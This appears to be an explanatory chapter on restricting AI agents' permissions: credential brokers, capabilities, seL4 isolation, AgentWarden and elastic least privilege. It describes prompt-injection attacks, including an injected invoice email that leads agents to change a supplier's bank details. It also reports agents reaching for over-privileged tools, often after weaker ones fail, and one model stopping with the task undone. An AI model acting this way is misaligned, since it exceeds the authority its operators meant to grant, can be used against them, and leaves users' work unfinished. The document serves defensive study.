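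Hartman's example is an agent that looks after a company's cloud systems. It reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database about the health of an application, opens a ticket when it finds a problem and messages the engineers on call. None of these permissions looks alarming, but if the database account can also read customer records, the agent can copy them into a message or ticket that many more people can see. A review of the database account or the messaging account alone would miss this risk, because it comes from the agent having access to both.

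Permissions also accumulate over time. AWS describes an agent that begins with read-only access and gains rights to write and delete as developers add new tools without removing old permissions. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every three months. The review should cover all of the agent's credentials together, including those for services outside the cloud account, which a cloud provider's tools may not show.

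Hartman has proposed a standard for a credential broker that would give the agent one narrow credential at a time. In Hartman's example, the agent would get a credential to read performance figures that lasts 60 seconds, and would have to ask again before querying the database. An attacker who took control of the agent during the first step would find only that one credential. The broker would grant low-risk requests automatically but require a person's approval for administrative or destructive ones.

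Storing many credentials in one place creates its own risk. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, which affected an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM routes requests to AI model providers and holds the keys companies use with those providers. Hartman's design would separate the component that approves requests from the one that issues credentials, so an attacker would have to break into both.

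Issuing credentials one at a time doesn't stop an agent from sharing data it has already read. After the database credential expires, the records are still in the model's context, and the agent can include them in a later message. To prevent this, the operator has to limit which data the agent can read, for instance by giving it a database account with access to error counts but not customer records.

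## Capability systems and task-specific permissions under test

A database account that can read error counts but not customer records has narrow permissions designed for one job. In most of the systems described so far, operators add such limits one at a time to an interface that starts out broad. In a capability system, a program instead starts with no authority and receives each permission separately.

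### References that carry their own permissions

An object capability is a reference that names a thing and permits specified operations on it. Hardy's compiler should have had one for its output file. In a system built entirely from such references, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. Knowing a file's name or running under a powerful account is not enough.

The holder can pass a capability to another program, but only in equal or weaker form. Write a capability as (o, R), where o is the object and R is the set of permitted operations. Its holder can give another program (o, R′) only if

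R′ ⊆ R

An agent that can read and write a project folder can give read access alone to a sub-agent, which it starts to do part of the job. The sub-agent can't then give anyone write access, because a program can pass on only permissions it has. Programmers call this reduction in permissions attenuation, and a cloud session policy similarly restricts a role's permissions. This rule limits each transfer, but a program can still accumulate authority over several transfers, as it can with cloud credentials.

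An operating system can enforce the rule by keeping capabilities in memory that no program can alter. Services on different machines can use cryptography instead. *CapSeal* (2026), a design for keeping secrets away from agents, cites macaroons as a practical example. Anyone holding one of these access tokens can add conditions to it, such as an expiry date, but nobody can remove them.

Surapani and colleagues consider a capability system different in kind from an ordinary permission check. A check is meant to catch a program misusing authority it has, while a capability system never gives the program authority unrelated to its task, so injected text can't lead an agent to use a right it lacks. They reviewed research up to mid-2026 and found no agent framework that applied the idea all the way from the user to the final tool. They also warn that a capability for a whole email service would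 still allow far too much.

### Building a wrapper on the same principles

Most control protocols don't offer capabilities of this kind, but a wrapper that restricts access can imitate them. Like a capability, the wrapper offers a fixed list of operations instead of accepting arbitrary commands. For example, it can limit a debugger to breakpoints, stacks and named variables.

A fixed operation can still be too broad if the agent can supply any value for its parameters. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving every parameter a type and a permitted range, and converting each value to a standard form before checking it. The folder check in Chrome's MCP server failed because it skipped that conversion. They also suggest that an email tool have separate permissions for drafting and sending, and for internal and external recipients. An agent could then draft a message to a customer without being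 able to send it.

The privileged tool needs its own process, because an agent that shares its process may be able to read the wrapper's credentials or change its rules. *CapSeal* keeps keys out of the agent's reach, as a credential broker does, and also ties each permission to one session.

Sub-agents should get less authority than the agent that starts them, and only for a limited time. But expiry at a set time works poorly for agents. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may outlive its task or expire partway through, and that a call that was appropriate as the first step may not be appropriate as the fiftieth. They suggest limiting the number of uses and revoking the token when the task ends or the user changes the instructions. A wrapper makes revocation simple because it can stop accepting requests without retrieving anything from the agent.

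The wrapper should send its log to a place the agent can't write to. Each record can include a hash of the previous one, so that later changes can be detected. The wrapper also has to take the caller's identity from the connection, since an agent following injected instructions could give a false name.

### A port scanner behind a narrow interface

A security team that tests its own network might give an agent a port scanner, a program that finds out which services a machine offers by sending traffic to its ports. Some scans require the program to construct network packets itself, which Linux allows only for processes with a special privilege. (Linux calls such privileges capabilities too, but they aren't references to particular objects.) Most of the agent's other tools don't need this privilege.

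Giving the privilege to the container where the agent runs all its commands would be easiest, but every command there would then have it, including any from injected text, and the container would be less isolated from its host.

A safer design uses two containers. In the first, the agent can run anything, but the container has minimal privileges and holds no passwords or keys. The second has the network privilege and the scanner. The agent can't run code there and can only send requests to a small interface that supports ordinary scans.

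Suppose this interface accepts a machine, a range of ports and one of two scan types. The agent asks to scan ports 1 to 1,000 on a test server. The wrapper checks that the server is on the team's list, that both port numbers are whole numbers in the valid range and that the scan type is one of the two allowed. It then builds the scanner's command itself and returns the open ports.

The interface leaves out the scanner's option to accept arbitrary scripts, which would let the agent run its own code inside the privileged container and defeat the separation. A proxy outside both containers also limits their traffic to a list of approved machines. The agent can't change that list, so a mistake in the wrapper wouldn't let a scan reach another company's network.

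Testers use scripts to look for particular faults, so leaving them out removes useful checks. The team could review the scripts it needs most and add each one as a fixed operation, or have a person run them. Scripts that don't need the extra privilege can run in the agent's own container. The scan results still need the same caution as any other untrusted text.

### Which tool an agent chooses

Operators need wrappers partly because agents don't reliably choose the weaker of two suitable tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents made an over-privileged choice more than 30% of the time. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite this result as evidence of the problem in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

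Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools. Any of the tools can complete the task, but three have far more authority than the task needs. In one scenario, a user wants to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications, and the other three bypass those checks, for example by writing directly to the database. Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that the weaker tools were sufficient.

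The first call to each weaker tool returns a temporary error, and the agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every weaker one. Rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after weaker ones failed. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in another 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. This is the overreach described at the start, and it occurred without an attacker.

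General safety training didn't reliably help. One method sharply reduced two small models' compliance with harmful requests, but the over-privileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at over-privilege itself cut Qwen3-8B's rate substantially, to 27.0% of scenarios, with little loss on general tests.

In an October follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler remedy on the same scenarios, with eight models and 27,456 runs. In some runs, they labelled each tool as "read", "write" or "administer" and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. In others, they told the agent to use minimum permissions and to retry a failed tool, or try other tools of the same level, before using a stronger one. They also tested the labels and instructions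 together, neither of them, and an irrelevant label showing response times.

They added a stricter measure as well. The original test doesn't penalise an agent that tries all three weaker tools once and then turns to a powerful one, although every weaker tool would have worked at the second attempt. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted safe completions, in which the agent finished the task without using a powerful tool at all. The results for six of the models, in percentages of scenarios, were:

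| Model | Over-privileged choice: no help | Over-privileged choice: label and instruction | Safe completion: no help | Safe completion: label | Safe completion: instruction | Safe completion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
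| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 2.0 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The label and instruction together almost solve the problem on the original measure, but the results for safe completions are much less encouraging. For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool. Without labels, Qwen3.5-397B switched to a powerful tool after one error when it had to publish an article. With labels, it tried all three weaker tools before using the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

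Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored low for a different reason. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An operator worried about a production database may be happy with that, but the job remains undone. Llama-3.1-8B often called tools that didn't exist, and did so more often when it saw labels.

The irrelevant label didn't reduce over-privileged choices in any model, so the information about privilege matters. Labels and a sentence of instruction are easy enough to add that they are worth including with any set of tools. But agents in these runs could still ignore them, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend them only as a complement to enforcement.

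### Agents on the seL4 kernel

seL4 is an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that decides every access through capabilities. Its developers have proved, with a computer checking the proofs, that in certain configurations the code follows its specification and a component can change only what its capabilities allow. Few systems come as close to Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify.

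In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) put each agent and each tool in a separate protection domain, a program with its own memory and capabilities. An agent calls a tool over a channel, and the kernel blocks the call if the agent has no capability for that channel. The kernel also gives the tool a number that identifies the agent, and the agent can't change it. A supervisor can stop one agent while the others keep working.

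Alhindi tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. The experiment covered 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, in banking and workplace chat. Alhindi ran each three times with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agent had a capability for every function in one arrangement, and only for the functions used in the benchmark's own solution to the task in the other. The model saw the same list of functions in both, so any difference came from what the kernel allowed.

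Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had every function available and in 7% when it had only the limited set. During the attacks, the agent made 2,095 calls to functions it didn't have, and the kernel refused them all. The agent completed 43% of its tasks under attack, down from 46%.

With narrow permissions and no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi correctly describes this drop as not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real drop of that size. Operators should allow for the possibility that narrow permissions make one task in ten fail.

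Alhindi also replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack needed, to represent an attacker in full control of the agent. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. Limiting the set of functions stopped 181 of those, or 73%. This figure is more useful for planning because it doesn't depend on how easily one model is fooled.

The permissions were about as good as possible because they came from a known solution to each task. Someone choosing them before knowing the task would probably allow more. The prototype also ran on an emulated machine in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover, and it relied on other trusted parts, including device drivers and the tools themselves.

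### Checking a whole team of agents

The same study tested whether several narrow agents remain safe together. Its example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One reads email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them and a coordinator divides the work.

Alhindi applied Meta's Rule of Two, under which an agent should combine at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, having access to private data, and being able to change something or send information out. All five agents passed individually. But they also pass text to each other, so a check has to follow where that text can go. Let T be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, S the set that private data can reach and C the set that can change or send something. The team breaks the rule if

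T ∩ S ∩ C ≠ ∅

Four of the five agents were in all three sets. Only one agent could open the mailbox, but email text could reach the four through the invoice agent or a shared record. In this design, seL4 fixes every channel in advance, so the check could find this before the system started.

Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with a test email that contained a genuine invoice and an injected instruction to change the supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and the coordinator changed the details in 7. No money went to the attacker during the runs, but later payments would have used the new account.

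The repair replaced the email agent with a small program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the instruction reached no agent and no bank details changed. The repair worked because the team needed only a few fixed fields. An agent that summarises customers' complaints needs the customers' own words, so its operator would have to remove private data or the power to act instead.

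*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) develops a more general method for companies with many agents. The method builds a graph of which agents can influence others, either by writing something the others read or by communicating directly, and looks for dangerous combinations. For example, an agent may have no access to confidential data but be able to approve access for someone else. Parisel illustrates the method on an example company but reports no experiment with running agents, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms it would raise.

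### Permissions inferred from a request

A personal assistant may summarise a report in the morning and edit code in the afternoon, so the permissions it needs change with the task. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) tested AgentWarden, which tries to infer the right permissions from each request. AgentWarden works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that offers at least 15 tools in every session.

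AgentWarden sorts the user's first message into one of six task types, such as summarising or web research, and gives the agent only the tools for that type. A separate component checks each tool call before it runs. Another uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to work out from past sessions which tools each task type needs.

Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden by running 400 ordinary tasks and 100 hostile ones on DeepSeek-chat. AgentWarden blocked 26.2% of the 447 tool calls it intercepted, including all 70 attempts to run shell commands, which a fixed rule always blocks. Of the hostile tasks, AgentWarden stopped 38, the model refused 54, and the other 8 produced no dangerous call. AgentWarden also blocked about 22 legitimate attempts to write files.

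Its results on AgentDojo were far weaker than seL4's:

| Arrangement | Model | Cases with an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done under attack | Tasks done without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, every function | gpt-4o-mini | 249, three runs each | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| seL4, only the task's functions | gpt-4o-mini | 249, three runs each | 7% | 43% | 58% |
| No AgentWarden | DeepSeek-chat | 949 | 90.3% | 78.5% | 90.7% |
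| AgentWarden | DeepSeek-chat | 949 | 88.9% | 77.1% | 89.7% |

The two experiments used different models and different selections of tasks, so only the change within each pair is informative. AgentWarden hardly reduced the number of completed tasks, but it prevented almost no attacks. Sidik and Rokach attribute this failure to AgentDojo placing its instructions in what tools return, while AgentWarden governs only calls to tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because seL4 also governs only calls and faced the same kind of attack.

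A likelier reason is how closely the permissions fitted each task. The seL4 experiment removed every function the task didn't use, including ordinary ones such as making a payment. AgentWarden set permissions by broad task type and restricted obviously dangerous tools most tightly. Blocking shell commands won't stop an attack that needs only a payment function.

### When a task changes midway

Narrow permissions suit a task that stays the same, but agents often discover what they need as they work. An assistant that begins by reading about a bug may later have to change the code. The operator can grant every permission at the start, which removes the protection of narrow permissions, or make the agent ask each time, but people soon stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

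They propose elastic least privilege. The agent has a small permanent set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually. The agent can see how much of the budget a permission uses, and can save some by returning the permission early. When the loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent loses the extra permissions whether or not it cooperates. Some combinations, such as all three properties in the Rule of Two, are forbidden regardless of the remaining budget.

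The price per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Each w is the power of one borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. Each h starts at 1 and is higher for permissions requested after many others. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of three properties. It is 1.5 when one of the properties is present and 3 when two are.

In the researchers' example, an agent has to repair a program in a public repository after reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted text. It borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute and finds the fault. It then adds write access for another six minutes. The basic price of holding both permissions is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, and a small surcharge for the repeated request raises it to about 14. The repair costs about 93 units (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14). Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes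 at the start would have cost 240 units.

In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before the budget stops it, but the forbidden-combination rule prevents publication.

Both examples come from a simulation with illustrative numbers the researchers chose, so they show how the rules work but not how a real agent would respond to prices. An overlapping group of researchers partly answered that question in the October test of privilege labels. Most models responded somewhat to a visible cost, but the test didn't include an enforced budget.

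The proposal has drawbacks. A session that has read both untrusted text and private data can't publish anything afterwards, so a user who wants to move private code to a public project needs the owner to grant an exception. An injected instruction could also use up the budget and block legitimate work. Because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds, the proposal would ban irreversible actions or require separate approval for them instead of relying on a time limit.

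### Blocked work, wrong guesses and misused permissions

Narrow tools also block legitimate work when the task hasn't changed. In the seL4 experiment, some tasks failed because the model tried a function that the task didn't need and the kernel refused it. The comparison required showing the model the full list of functions. Outside the experiment, a system could hide the forbidden ones, as AgentWarden does, which should reduce such attempts. Clear refusals may help too. Under elastic least privilege, a refusal includes the reason and any cheaper alternative, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

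A person will still need to review some refusals. Surapani and colleagues argue that simply asking people to allow an action doesn't tell them what authority they are granting. They would show the operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request. The person could then approve it once, narrow it, edit it or refuse. They would ask only about actions with serious consequences, such as payments and deletions, and would log routine reads without asking. This is sensible, though nobody yet knows how many of these requests people will read carefully in a day.

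Permissions inferred from a prompt can be too broad or too narrow. AgentWarden couldn't confidently classify about 12% of sessions, so it gave them a cautious, read-only set of tools. Restricting access is the right response to uncertainty, but it will frustrate a user whose unusual request involves editing a file. AgentWarden's trained component failed more seriously in production testing, choosing only a memory-search tool for every type of task. AgentWarden detects this failure and falls back on handwritten rules.

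An attacker can exploit the same weakness, since a manipulated prompt may lead the system to infer permissions that are too broad. An operator can let the system infer which permissions a task needs, but should set the outer limit by hand. For example, if the operator forbids any session from combining access to customer records with external email, a wrong guess about the task can't grant both.

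The hardest problem is misuse of an operation that the task needs. Every attack that succeeded against the narrow permissions on seL4 used only functions the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent had been given to pay a bill. Browser allowlists have the same limit, because an agent can misuse an approved site.

One response is to narrow the capability so that it permits payment only to suppliers on a fixed list. Another is to divide the operation. The payments team has one agent approve payments and another make them, but Alhindi notes that the approving agent can still accept a false invoice.

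A third approach is to track where each value came from. Alhindi cites CaMeL, a design in which a trusted model writes the plan from the user's request alone and a separate program records the source of every value. A rule can then block a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email, even if nothing has identified the email as malicious. But it would also block payment of a legitimate bill whose account details arrived by email, unless the user confirmed the account or the firm already had it on file.

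None of these replies deals fully with what an agent can learn by combining sources. An assistant with proper access to a calendar, an inbox and a contact list may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of mechanism and found none that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task requires. Two helped in part, by tracking how data flows or recording where it came from.

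### Measuring the cost of narrowing

A system that refuses every request stops every attack, so a low attack rate proves little by itself. Surapani and colleagues propose that tests also measure:

- how often the system refuses legitimate requests
- how many approvals it asks of people
- how much delay it adds
- how much work it takes to write the rules
- how well it copes with attackers who adapt to it

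They would also grade successful attacks by the authority the attacker gained, because a simple success rate counts an attack that reads a public calendar the same as one that empties a bank account.

AgentWarden added an average of 340 milliseconds to each call on AgentDojo, a delay a user would hardly notice while waiting for a model. Alhindi didn't measure speed, because times from an emulated machine would be misleading. Neither experiment had a person answering approval requests, so we don't yet know how many interruptions to expect in a normal working day.

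The effort of writing rules may decide whether operators use such systems. Alhindi's generator turns a short policy file into a complete seL4 system, and the list of objects and capabilities it produces for the payments team is 60,207 lines long. Programs can check such a list, but few people would read it. Most existing agent software also can't run directly on seL4, so developers have to rewrite it or put it in a virtual machine. Alhindi cites studies of CHERI, another capability technology, in which developers understood the principle but struggled to turn it into working code.
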